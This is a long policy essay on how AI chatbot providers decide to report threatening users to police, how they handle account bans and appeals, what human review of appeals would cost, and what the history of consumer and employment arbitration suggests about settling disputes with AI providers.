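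The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns of such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the victim. OpenAI is right that its position is different, because its reviewers never meet the user and Van Rootselaar apparently never named her eventual victims. But its staff read her conversations partly to decide whether to call the police, so it can't easily argue that it had no responsibility for that decision.

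British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating. OpenAI is challenging an order for documents in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would create a digital safety regulator (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026) and require companies to report their criteria and processes for notifying the police (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026). This is more sensible than requiring companies to report every threat to the police. A regulator could question a bad threshold for notification before someone dies, and companies would have less reason to report everything for fear of a fine.

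### Where to set the threshold

A lower reporting threshold would catch some attackers that a stricter one misses, but it would also send the police to many more harmless people. Suppose a provider reports 100 users a year, of whom 10 are preparing an attack. With a lower threshold, it reports another 1,000, of whom 5 are preparing an attack. If the police stop half of the attackers reported to them, the lower threshold prevents two or three more attacks, and the police investigate 995 more harmless people.

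That could be a good trade if an officer phones or visits quietly, but it is a much worse one if armed officers force their way in, because people sometimes die in such raids. The police also have limited time. If they can check only 500 reports a year and can't tell which are serious, they will reach about 7 of the 15 attackers, compared with 10 under the strict threshold.

The legal scholar Emily Laidlaw called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). Osman (2026) reports that advocates worry efforts to prevent another attack could expose people's intimate conversations with chatbots. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because he can't face telling a person, but he may tell nobody if he expects the police to find out.

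A provider can limit these costs by asking for better evidence of danger without insisting on a date.

| What the conversations show | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| Violent fiction about invented people and places | Refuse dangerous requests, but make no report |
| A real person or place, but no clear plan | Have a specialist read the conversations, and normally ask the user to explain |
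| A real target and a detailed plan or a weapon, but no date | Report within a day or two, unless there is good evidence that the plan is fictional |
| A real target and an attack that seems close | Call the police immediately |

The novelist who asked about his former employer's security guards belongs in the second row, and his earlier chapters should be enough to resolve his case. Based on Stacey's account, Van Rootselaar belonged in the third row. The user who asked about a pathogen and a busy railway station belongs in the fourth.

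A provider should be more willing to report a dangerous user to the police if it plans to ban them. While the account is open, staff can see whether a plan develops. After a ban, the user may continue with another company or on paper, where the provider's staff can't see it.

The provider should also consider which police force will receive the report. A threat against a school is worth reporting almost anywhere, but police in some countries might torture a suspect or use the conversations to find his political allies. In its policy on government data requests, OpenAI (2026) requires legal demands to be consistent with international human rights norms. OpenAI should apply a similar test when it contacts the police on its own initiative.

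### Who decides, and what they write down

Trained investigators should be able to make an emergency report without asking an executive, since a delay of a few hours could matter. Less urgent cases can wait for a second reviewer and someone experienced in assessing violent threats. If they disagree, they can describe the case to an outside expert without naming the user. Executives responsible for the company's reputation or revenue shouldn't be able to veto a report, whether or not that happened at OpenAI.

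Legislators should set the broad standard for reporting users to the police, because it affects people who never agreed to the company's terms. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* objects that an American company made the Tumbler Ridge decision and no Canadian regulator could scrutinise it. Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) opposes using online harms law to push companies to report more private chats. Both positions have merit. A regulator could review a company's criteria and a sample of its decisions without demanding more reports.

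When the company seriously considers reporting a user, it should record which messages it relied on, what evidence suggested innocence, who recommended a report, who made the decision, and why, even if it decides against reporting. A record from June 2025 should show whether anyone overruled OpenAI's investigators, and a court or regulator could check it. One California bill takes a similar approach to users in crisis. According to the California State Assembly, it would require a human moderator to review a credible message in context and document what to do.

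Referral records also need to include the outcome. If the police clear someone, the company should correct its file and reconsider any ban that rested on the same suspicion. Recording outcomes also lets the company count how many of its reports were useful. OpenAI publishes the number of emergency requests it receives from governments (28 in the first half of 2026), but in those cases officials approached the company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a count of the threats it reported voluntarily.

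### When to tell the user

Telling someone at once that the police are coming could be disastrous if he is holding a gun. When the danger has passed, the company should normally tell him what it sent, to whom and why, and the delay should have the same kind of end date as for any other delayed notice. Otherwise he can't correct a mistake in a police file that he doesn't know exists.

OpenAI already promises to notify users before it gives their data to a government that demands it, unless the law forbids notice or circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice could be dangerous. If a court order delays the notice, OpenAI sends it once the order expires. The promise doesn't cover reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. Extending it to those reports would be a modest change, with an exception for cases in which notice might expose whoever raised the alarm.

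### Whether companies should share ban lists

A shared list of banned users would make it harder for someone banned from ChatGPT for planning an attack to continue planning it with Claude or Gemini. It wouldn't have solved the most obvious problem at Tumbler Ridge, which was that OpenAI failed to recognise a user it had already banned.

A shared list would also make mistakes far more damaging, because switching to another company is currently the easiest remedy for a wrongful ban. If five companies enforced one another's bans and 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in early 2026 were wrong, the owners of 114,000 accounts could lose access to all five. Competitors who agree on which customers to refuse might also break antitrust law.

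Other industries share information more cautiously. Lantern, a programme that technology companies launched in 2023, lets members exchange signals about accounts involved in child sexual exploitation, but each member investigates before it acts. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, holds a database of suspected fraudsters that banks and other members can check. Members need evidence strong enough to report to the police before they add someone. Entries expire within six years, and people can ask to see their own entries and challenge them.

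AI companies should share with each other the fingerprints of known abuse images and the web addresses that hackers use, since these rarely identify an innocent person. They should share a user's identity only when they have clear and convincing evidence of a grave danger, such as a planned massacre, and not for ghostwriting homework or reselling a subscription. A company that receives a user's identity should treat it as a reason to review the account, not as proof of misuse, and should delete it if the first company reverses its decision.

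## Appeals inside the company

A user who wants a ban reversed usually has to ask the company that imposed it. This is an internal appeal, and it does little good unless the company might really reach a different answer. Suppose a provider bans the accountancy firm's employee over his 20 imitation bank emails, and he appeals with a message in which his manager ordered the training exercise. A real appeal would give him:

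- a new decision-maker, because the person who banned him would have to admit their own mistake
- a reviewer who can read the whole conversation, not just the label "phishing"
- a chance to add facts, which here means attaching the manager's message
- an answer by a fixed date
- reasons, so that he can ask his manager to confirm the message if the reviewer suspects a forgery
- a reviewer with the power to restore his access, files and subscription.

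The reviewer's access to the conversation is especially important because outsiders rarely get it. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms fail to supply the disputed content in the vast majority of the centre's cases about suspended accounts. The company's reviewer may therefore be the only person besides the user who ever reads the evidence.

A deadline for reviewing appeals is a modest requirement. Bark, an online marketplace for local services, promises a review within 14 days on its help page *What happens after I submit my appeal?*. Most accounts stay active in the meantime, but those that Bark has suspended indefinitely do not.

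An appeal requires more than running the same classifier again. If a classifier has wrongly banned 1,000 people and rereads the same conversations, it will probably ban nearly all of them again. A different model that repeats half of those mistakes and gets 90% of the other cases right would restore 450 accounts. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's would restore 900. New facts can help any of these reviews, so even a second automated check is more useful if it considers the manager's message.

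### What Article 20 requires

Article 20 of the DSA nearly matches this list. Online platforms must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after they learn of a decision, including a decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must handle the complaint in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, and reverse the decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must also send a reasoned reply that mentions the outside bodies the user can turn to next. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them by automated means alone.

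The article doesn't set a number of days for the reply or require a different person to decide. The requirement that decisions be "not solely" automated is also easy to meet if one employee can approve 200 rejections an hour, or one every 18 seconds. A platform whose staff work at that speed should expect to face the argument that defeated Uber in Amsterdam.

Some platforms don't meet even the basic requirements. *Rights without reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that platforms often left out the reference numbers people need to follow up a case, and that some had no internal complaint procedure.

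Article 20 probably doesn't reach bans over private chats, so most banned chatbot users depend on whatever procedure the provider has chosen to offer.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

OpenAI takes appeals through the link in its ban email or through a web form. It asks users for their account details, the context of their use and any steps they have taken to resolve the problem. It also asks for the dates of any suspected break-in and the details of any unauthorised charges, questions that suit a user whose account was hacked better than a novelist whose fiction was flagged. It promises a reply "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline.

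In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that "a human agent" reviews appeals against account terminations. In the cover letter to its 2025 report, it wrote only that "human oversight and safeguards" supplement its automated systems. The omission is weak evidence that the practice changed, because the letter is a short summary published beside detailed templates. But OpenAI also uses weaker wording on its moderation page, updated in May 2026, where it says that it "may reassess" a decision after an appeal and will reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds.

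Anthropic's banned users have to log in to their accounts to reach the appeal form. Anthropic says that its Safeguards team "can further investigate" the ban, and warns that replies are taking longer than normal. The same team designs and runs Anthropic's detection systems, and people who built a classifier may be slow to believe that it was wrong. A different employee may well handle the appeal, but Anthropic doesn't promise this. Anthropic does better on access to data, because banned users can export at least some of their files without waiting for the appeal.

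When Google suspends users of its coding tools, a message in the product invites them to appeal. Some users say that Google was still missing its 72-hour target for replies in May 2026. In *Google AI Pro subscriber* (2026), a thread on Google's forum, one user had heard nothing after about seven days. *Paying customer blocked by automated False Positive (Antigravity/Gemini CLI)* describes a two-week wait and a reply from Google's subscription support saying that it had no access to such suspensions. Even a deadline that a company often misses helps users a little, because they know when to follow up.

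### Rejections within minutes

Many OpenAI users suspect that nobody read their appeals. Vetalsmirnov, in *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, describes a small Telegram bot that had written about 200 video scripts over several months. OpenAI closed the account and rejected the appeal "within seconds". seeyoshirun, in *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, reports a rejection after 16 minutes. OpenAI had accused this user of involvement with child abuse material. The user, who writes adult romance, says every character in a sexual scene was at least 22. VPNLab's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) quotes a subscriber whose second, detailed appeal failed in about a minute.

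OpenAI rejected Vetalsmirnov's appeal within a few seconds, too quickly for anyone to have read it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lets software decide appeals, because its system may have misclassified a first appeal as a repeat. The rejection included the words "the original decision stands", and users in *Has anyone successfully had a support case reviewed by a human?* automatically received much the same reply when they appealed a second time. If so, Vetalsmirnov got no review because of a fault rather than a policy.

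A rejection after 16 minutes is harder to interpret. seeyoshirun called it "mathematically impossible" for a human to have reviewed the account's long history that quickly, but a reviewer might have needed only the flagged conversation, which someone could read in that time if they opened the appeal as soon as it arrived. An automated rejection seems at least as likely. Even if a human did review the appeal, working that fast and asking no questions would offer little reassurance when the accusation is this serious.

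Some of the fastest replies came from ordinary customer support rather than the appeals process. Several users in the thread emailed support after losing an appeal and, within about a minute, received a message labelled as AI-generated that closed the case and referred them back to the appeal form. OpenAI openly automates part of its support. Its designated contact point for EU users is an AI chat interface, with a telephone number as well.

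Users can also be wrong about who read their appeal. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) was sure that "no human looked at it". An OpenAI employee answered that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually, but outsiders can't check either claim.

Contradictory replies are better evidence of a broken process, because the contradiction doesn't depend on whether the user is innocent. *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* (2026) reports that OpenAI first said it had reviewed the appeal and stood by its decision. Four days after the ban, OpenAI rejected the appeal again, on the grounds that more than 180 days had passed since the ban. Another developer, in the thread about human review, says he was told in a single email that his ban notice had contained no appeal link and that he should use that link. OpenAI also contradicted itself with the subscriber whose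 account it promised to restore, later saying that it was upholding a "warning".

A successful appeal doesn't always restore what the user lost, either. One user in that thread got an apology for a mistaken warning but still couldn't log in. VPNLab mentions another who got an apology and their account back, but not their paid plan. OpenAI's staff referred one banned user in *Account Deactivated* to its Privacy Portal for their data, but the Pro 5x subscriber had already tried the portal and found no way to export anything.

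All these stories come from people who were still unhappy enough to post, so they can't show how often appeals go wrong. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) ("Breaking: OpenAI begins banning accounts en masse") mentions a case with a better outcome, in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "cyber abuse" after he reverse-engineered software. OpenAI restored his account 11 days later, apologised, and told him it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

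OpenAI could settle most of these arguments by adding one line to each reply to state whether a person read the appeal and which of the user's points they considered.

### Appeals decided by AI

Meta has gone further than the AI companies have said they will. In March 2026 it announced that AI would make more of the decisions about which accounts break its rules and would also handle appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. Constantin describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for fraud that March. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

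Meta replied that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts the New York Times had asked about. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the appeals failed to catch the mistakes. Neither does Meta's claim that its new AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than its staff, because that claim is about moderation in general. A tool that is better at spotting fraud across many posts may be no better at judging Hanson's explanation.

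Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was more accurate. Few of the tasks resembled a ban appeal, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human who glances at the classifier's verdict will improve it. The reviewer should probably read the conversation and the user's explanation and form a view before looking at the classifier's score.

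A provider could test whether an AI model should grant appeals on its own by giving the same 2,000 appeals to the model and to human reviewers. A separate panel that didn't know which decisions were the model's would judge the cases on which they disagreed. If the model restored more innocent users than the reviewers did, without also restoring more scammers, that would be a strong reason to let it grant appeals.

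People are better placed than software to reject appeals, because they can call the accountancy firm, notice when a rule makes no sense in an unusual case, and be held responsible for the answer. A scammer can also write an appeal designed to fool an AI reviewer. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A sensible compromise is to let software restore accounts in clear, low-risk cases and send everything else to a person.

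### What human review would cost

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 99,500 hours. Anthropic would need about 125 reviewers if each spent 800 hours on appeals in half a year, which allows for holidays, training and breaks. At $50 an hour including overheads, the reviews would cost about $5 million, or $12.50 per appeal, which is less than one month of a $20 subscription.

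In fifteen minutes, a reviewer can read a flagged conversation and a short explanation, but cannot check a visa or telephone an employer. Doubling the time would double the cost, but that still looks affordable for a company of Anthropic's size.

Hiring fast enough is probably the bigger problem. In the previous half-year, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals, which about 16 reviewers could have handled at the same pace. It would have needed more than 100 additional reviewers within months, all trained to read private conversations and judge them fairly. Some delay is therefore understandable, but the appeals rose because Anthropic increased its bans eightfold, so it could have planned for them.

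Merging related appeals would save time without disadvantaging users. When Anthropic suspended about 70 people at the agricultural technology company, it offered each a personal appeal form. Seventy separate reviews would take 17.5 hours, while one review of the company's account might take half an hour.

### Sorting appeals, and who loses

A provider can also reduce the work by giving some appeals less time than others. The table uses invented shares of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals.

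| How the provider sorts | Hours | Reviewers | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting: 15 minutes each | 99,500 | 125 | People facing grave accusations, whose cases need longer |
| By severity: an hour for the gravest 5%, 15 minutes for the next 35%, 5 minutes for the rest | 74,600 | 93 | People with a complicated defence to a minor charge |
| By certainty: 5 minutes for the half the software is surest about, 15 for the rest | 66,300 | 83 | Unusual users whom the software confidently misjudges |
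| By payment: 15 minutes for the 20% who pay or are businesses, software alone for the rest | 19,900 | 25 | Everyone on a free account |

Sorting by severity is the fairest of these. It gives someone accused of planning an attack four times as much review time as before, and total review time still falls by a quarter. But an account in the wrong country sounds minor, even though a reviewer would need to check several documents for the Russian in New Zealand. Reviewers should be able to move such cases into the queue for longer reviews.

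The software's certainty is a riskier guide, because it is what the user disputes. A match with a known abuse image deserves some trust, but a high score for "violent planning" deserves less when the user is a novelist, because well-written chapters may look more like a real plan. The provider can guard against this by fully reviewing a random 5% of the cases the software is sure about. This would take about 1,660 more hours, or two more reviewers, and would show whether the short reviews were missing innocent people.

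Sorting appeals by whether the user pays saves the most but is the hardest to defend. A student on a free account can lose a term's notes, while a company may have a second provider ready. Businesses have a good claim to a fast review when thousands of customers are waiting for their product to work again, but that is a reason to consider how many people a ban affects, and payment is only a rough guide to that number.

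Reviewing paying users' appeals first can have much the same effect as refusing to review free users' appeals. Suppose the provider employs 100 reviewers, who can decide 320,000 appeals in six months, leaving 78,000 undecided. If paying users always go first, all 78,000 will be from free users, and about a quarter of the free users who appealed will still be waiting. It would be fairer to reserve some reviewers for the oldest cases, whoever filed them.

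### Keeping bad actors from flooding the system

One objection to offering appeals is that scammers will appeal too. Most banned users have not appealed so far, but appealing is getting easier because a chatbot can write a thousand plausible appeals in an afternoon. If the owners of all 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned had appealed, reviewing their appeals at 15 minutes each would have taken 2.85 million hours and nearly 3,600 reviewers, more than any company would hire to review appeals from spammers.

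Reviewers can dismiss many useless appeals in seconds. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* covers the appeals process for people who report a Tumblr post and want to contest the result. Of 153 appeals, 144 (94%) were invalid because they didn't challenge any decision on an earlier report.

Identity checks work better against mass appeals. A scammer with 10,000 banned accounts could otherwise use up 2,500 hours of reviewers' time. If he has to show that a different real person stands behind each account, most of his appeals will disappear. But honest users must also hand a passport to a company that has just accused them of misuse, and some have no passport. A provider should therefore start with the data it already has. According to 机器之心, OpenAI began in early November to limit how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. A provider could use the same links to group a scammer's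 appeals into one case, and demand documents only when an appeal seems to belong to such a group. It should use the documents only to count people, not as new evidence for the ban, and delete them afterwards.

Limiting users to one appeal per ban is reasonable if they have received a proper notice and a reasoned reply, but there should be an exception for important new evidence. OpenAI often tells users after a single rejection that it will consider no further appeals. A user who had to guess at the accusation has then lost the only chance to answer it. A strict limit would also have kept out a user who, according to a poster in the thread about human review, regained access after 21 days and two failed appeals.

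The provider also needs to reopen cases itself when it discovers a fault. Madbaron believed he had lost his account in a mass suspension, apparently the one in early June. He also believed that OpenAI had restored everyone except those who had already appealed and lost. OpenAI's employee replied that his ban came a day before the mass suspension and was unrelated. But support had told him that it was "unable to override or manually re-review" any final decision, even if a broader fix came later. If that is how the system works, a wrongly suspended user who appeals promptly can end up worse off than one who does nothing.

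Penalties for abusing appeals need the most care. YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, more than one for every five complaints it decided, according to Maynard's figures. Some of those people were surely wasting YouTube's time, but a rate that high could also discourage users with a good case. Limits on complaints can also help a company resist accountability. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems and lists restricting people's ability to contest a decision among six ways institutions do this. The disputes were mostly prominent ones, so the list doesn't show how common the tactic is. An AI company can avoid the suspicion that it is using this tactic by penalising only people who forge evidence or file appeals in bulk, and never someone who was merely wrong.

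## What private arbitration has shown

A ChatGPT user who loses an internal appeal usually can't take the dispute to court. Outside Europe, OpenAI's terms require arbitration for most disputes, in which a private judge makes a binding decision. American employers, lenders and phone companies have required individuals to arbitrate for decades, so there is a fair amount of evidence on what happens when the company that wrote the contract also pays the arbitrator.

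### From merchants to phone customers

Arbitration suits merchants well. Two cotton traders who disagree about a shipment can ask someone who knows cotton to settle the matter in days. Both had a say in the contract, and either may bring the next case. But American courts often refused to enforce agreements to arbitrate, so business groups lobbied Congress. In 1925 it passed the Federal Arbitration Act, which made these agreements as enforceable as any other contract.

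*Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) recounts how the U.S. Supreme Court expanded the Federal Arbitration Act in the 1980s, and critics began to argue that private arbitration favoured the companies that used it most. In 1991 the Court held that a manager had to arbitrate his age discrimination claim. Arbitration then spread quickly through employment contracts.

*AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) made these clauses far more valuable to companies. AT&T had charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. Their contract required arbitration and barred class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. California's courts refused to enforce such bars in many consumer contracts because hardly anyone would pursue such a small loss alone. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Act overrides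 California's rule.

AT&T's clause was unusually generous. If an arbitrator awarded a customer more than AT&T's last offer, the company would pay at least $7,500 and twice the customer's legal fees. AT&T would therefore probably have refunded the Concepcions as soon as they complained, but it could have kept the money of all the customers who didn't complain.

Users affected by OpenAI's wrongful suspensions of 5 June 2026 have a similar problem. Many probably lost only a few dollars' worth of service, too little to interest a lawyer. A class action would suit them well because a single fault seems to have caused all the suspensions. It would help less with ordinary bans, because a novelist and a suspected phisher need different evidence to clear themselves.

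### Do companies that keep coming back win more?

An employer may appear before the same arbitrator many times, while an employee will probably appear only once. An arbitrator who wants more work therefore has a reason to please the employer. Researchers use the term "repeat player effect" for the advantage that companies gain from returning to arbitration, whatever its cause.

*Employment Arbitration* (Amsler 1997, published under the name Lisa Bingham) examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994. Employers that appeared more than once in the sample won significantly more often than those that appeared only once. Employees who won against the first group recovered 11% of what they had claimed, compared with 48% against the second. The sample was small, and employees may have made more inflated claims against large employers.

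A California law later gave researchers much more data by requiring arbitration bodies to publish basic facts about their consumer and employment cases. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest such body for employment disputes, published data on its cases nationwide. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) used this data to examine 3,945 employment cases from 2003 to 2007, of which 1,213 ended in an award after a hearing. Employees won some money in 31.6% of the awards involving employers that appeared once and 16.9% of those involving repeat employers.

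This gap doesn't prove that the arbitrators were biased. Large employers can hire better lawyers, and they may treat their staff more fairly. They may also settle strong claims early, leaving mostly weak ones for the arbitrator. Suppose an experienced employer and an inexperienced one each face 100 claims, half of them good. The experienced employer settles 40 of the good claims, so 10 good and 50 bad ones reach a hearing. The inexperienced employer settles only 27, so 23 good and 50 bad ones do. An arbitrator who never made a mistake would rule against the experienced employer 17% of the time and the inexperienced one 32% of the time, which is almost exactly the gap Colvin found.

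Colvin therefore also compared repeat employers with each other. Employees won 18.6% of awards when the arbitrator heard only one of the employer's cases, but 12.0% when the arbitrator heard several. Employees won about 26 of the 216 awards in the second group, and would have won about 40 at the higher rate.

This result is more worrying, because settling good claims early should help an employer equally before any arbitrator. The arbitrators may have favoured these employers to get more work, or the employers may have learned which arbitrators tended to rule for them. The second would be unfair to employees, who have no comparable experience, even if the arbitrators were honest. But an employer with 200 cases is more likely than one with two to meet the same arbitrator again, so part of this effect could come from the employer's size.

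Later research on employment cases is divided. According to Disputing's *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*, Horton and Chandrasekher found that employees did worse against the employers that arbitrated most often, but that it made no difference whether the arbitrator had handled that employer's cases before. Social Science Space's *Anything but Arbitrary* reports that a later study by Colvin and Mark Gough found employees did worse in both situations.

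The evidence on consumers is also mixed. Drahozal and Zyontz's *An Empirical Study of AAA Consumer Arbitrations* (2010) examined 301 awards from 2007. They found some signs of a repeat player effect, in which businesses that arbitrate often do better, but thought the most likely cause was that experienced businesses settled the stronger claims. Horton and Chandrasekher's *After the Revolution* (2015) examined 4,839 cases that consumers filed with the AAA between July 2009 and December 2013, and found that companies with more arbitration experience did better. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New empirical study of AAA arbitrations is a study in contradictions* (2015), by two lawyers who defend companies, objected that earlier researchers, including those at the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had found no such effect.

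Chandrasekher and Horton later acknowledged, in an abstract published by Public Citizen, that nobody had yet separated the benefit of experience from the effects of other traits of companies that arbitrate often. So there is good evidence that frequent users of arbitration win more, and weaker evidence that arbitrators favour them. An AI provider would be a repeat player in almost every case, while most banned users would be appearing for the first time.

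These studies also miss everyone who never filed a claim. The 4,839 consumer cases amount to about 1,075 a year for the whole United States. According to Preti Flaherty's *Lessons From "Arbitration Nation"* (2019), *Arbitration Nation* covered 40,775 consumer, employment and medical malpractice cases that people filed with four arbitration bodies between 2010 and 2016, which is still only about 6,000 a year.

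Arbitration has advantages for people who use it. The cases Colvin studied took an average of 362 days to reach an award, about half the time federal court cases took to reach trial. Employers paid all the arbitration fees beyond a small filing fee in 97% of cases. Employees won less often and received less than in court, but the two groups of cases may have differed too much for a fair comparison.

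### The National Arbitration Forum

Researchers who count wins and losses may miss a serious conflict of interest. On 14 July 2009, Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the National Arbitration Forum, which handled consumer debt cases. The Forum presented itself as independent, but the lawsuit alleged that an investment group held stakes in both the Forum and a major debt collection business. The Forum had received 214,000 consumer claims in 2006, nearly 60% of them from law firms with ties to that business.

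Within days, the Forum agreed to stop taking new consumer cases. It did not admit the allegations.

The Forum's critics had already pointed out that lenders won almost all of its cases. This was weak evidence of bias, because lenders also win most debt cases in ordinary courts, where many borrowers owe the money and never respond. The ownership links were much stronger evidence, but finding them required an attorney general's power to demand documents, which a borrower with a $3,000 debt did not have.

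Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor who arbitrated for the Forum, also described how it treated her. She had decided a series of cases in favour of a credit card company. After she awarded about $48,000 to a cardholder, the company objected to her, and the Forum removed her from the company's other cases. A company that can do this can influence other arbitrators without bribing them, because they will understand that they may lose work if they rule against it.

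### How well did the minimum standards hold?

Arbitration bodies had tried to prevent such problems. In 1995, a group that included the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and lawyers for employers, employees and unions agreed on a Due Process Protocol for employment disputes. An AAA committee wrote a similar protocol for consumers in 1998. Both call for affordable fees, the right to bring a lawyer, and an impartial arbitrator who can order whatever a court could. The consumer protocol also calls for a reasonably convenient location and the right to use a small claims court instead of arbitration.

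The AAA enforces its standards by refusing cases. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, whose task force Drahozal chaired, reported that in 2007 the AAA turned away at least 85 consumer cases, more than 9% of its consumer caseload, because the businesses had not complied. Some businesses rewrote their clauses as a result. So a company that needs the AAA to hear its disputes has good reason to follow the protocol.

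But a company that dislikes the AAA's standards can name another body. The National Arbitration Forum took the debt collection cases even though it had published its own "Arbitration Bill of Rights". Colvin cautions that the AAA may be unusually willing to adopt and monitor such standards, so his results may not apply to other bodies. Even at the AAA, he found a strong repeat player effect years after the 1995 protocol.

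### Thousands of claims at once

Requiring a company to pay the arbitrator protects individuals, but it has also given their lawyers a new way to put pressure on companies. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had made its couriers agree to individual arbitration. In 2019, thousands of them filed claims at once, arguing that DoorDash should have treated them as employees. The American Arbitration Association asked DoorDash for $1,900 per case, nearly $12 million in total, and DoorDash refused to pay. In February 2020 a federal judge, William Alsup, ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees. He called it hypocritical for DoorDash to prefer a class settlement after it had taken away the couriers' right to a class action.

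Mass arbitration makes small claims expensive to ignore, but it works almost as well for invalid claims as for valid ones. A company may settle because $1,900 per case is too much to spend on finding out which couriers' claims are valid. Amazon faced more than 75,000 demands over recordings by its Alexa devices, and in 2021 it removed arbitration from its consumer terms.

Other companies looked for rules that would make mass claims cheaper. Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, switched to a new arbitration company, New Era ADR. New Era's rules let an arbitrator decide three cases from a large group and apply the results to the rest. The other customers could not take part in those three cases or see what happened in them. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court found the arrangement unconscionable, meaning too unfair to bind the customers, and refused to enforce it.

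OpenAI has a milder rule. If at least 25 users with the same or similar lawyers file much the same claim within 90 days, the arbitration body groups the claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. At DoorDash's $1,900 per case, 5,000 separate claims would cost OpenAI $9.5 million, but 100 batches would cost $190,000 if the fee for a batch were the same as for a single case.

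OpenAI's rule is fairer than New Era's because nobody has to accept a result from someone else's batch. It would work well for 50 people suspended because of the same technical fault. But if each user had to explain a different conversation, an eight-hour hearing would give each of them less than ten minutes. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Google seeks to change the rules as advertisers file arbitration demands* describes a similar rule in Google's advertising terms from July 2026, with batches of up to 100.

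### A faster procedure for domain names

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) shows how quickly a private procedure can work. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, adopted it in 1999 for disputes over domain names such as those ending in .com. To take over a domain name, a trademark owner must prove that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The holder has 20 days to answer, and the panel normally decides within 14 days of its appointment.

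In a domain name dispute, the panel can cancel or transfer the address, but it can't award money. A holder who loses can put the transfer on hold by filing a lawsuit within ten business days. This is in some ways a better model for a banned account than employment arbitration, because the panel decides who gets to use the thing in dispute and the holder can still go to court.

The UDRP also has a serious weakness because it lets the trademark owner choose the body that hears the case. Geist's *Fair.com?* (2001) counted the outcomes of more than 3,000 published decisions. Trademark owners won about 82% of cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization and 83% at the National Arbitration Forum, which Minnesota later sued. They won only 63% at a smaller rival, eResolution, which attracted few cases and soon closed.

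The way each body chose its panellists also seemed to matter. Trademark owners won 83% of cases with one panellist, whom the body picked, but 60% of those with three, where both sides had a say in the choice. Defenders of the system replied that many holders never answer, and that these holders usually lose and won't pay for a larger panel. This could explain much of the difference, but not why the Forum gave more than half of its single-panellist cases to six people, who ruled for the trademark owner about 94% of the time.

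### Where disputes with AI providers go

The large AI providers differ considerably on who decides their disputes with customers. The table covers customers outside Europe. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok.

| Provider and customers | Who decides | Class actions | Could the terms allow an order to restore access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | An arbitrator, or a small claims court | Barred | Yes |
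| Anthropic, consumers | San Francisco courts | Not barred | Yes |
| Anthropic, businesses | An arbitrator in San Francisco | Barred | Yes |
| Google, consumers | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Not barred | Yes |
| SpaceXSI, consumers | Courts in two Texas counties, or an arbitrator if that clause fails | Barred | Only from a court |

New ChatGPT users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, though few are likely to think about a ban that early. Everyone else must give OpenAI 60 days to settle a dispute informally before filing with National Arbitration and Mediation, a private company. The arbitrator must be a retired judge or a lawyer with a California licence. OpenAI won't seek its legal costs from a user unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous.

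Small claims court may be a better option for an American user who wants a refund, because filing is cheap and users don't need a lawyer. Either way, the cap in OpenAI's terms would limit what it owes a user with a $20 monthly subscription to $240, the price of twelve months.

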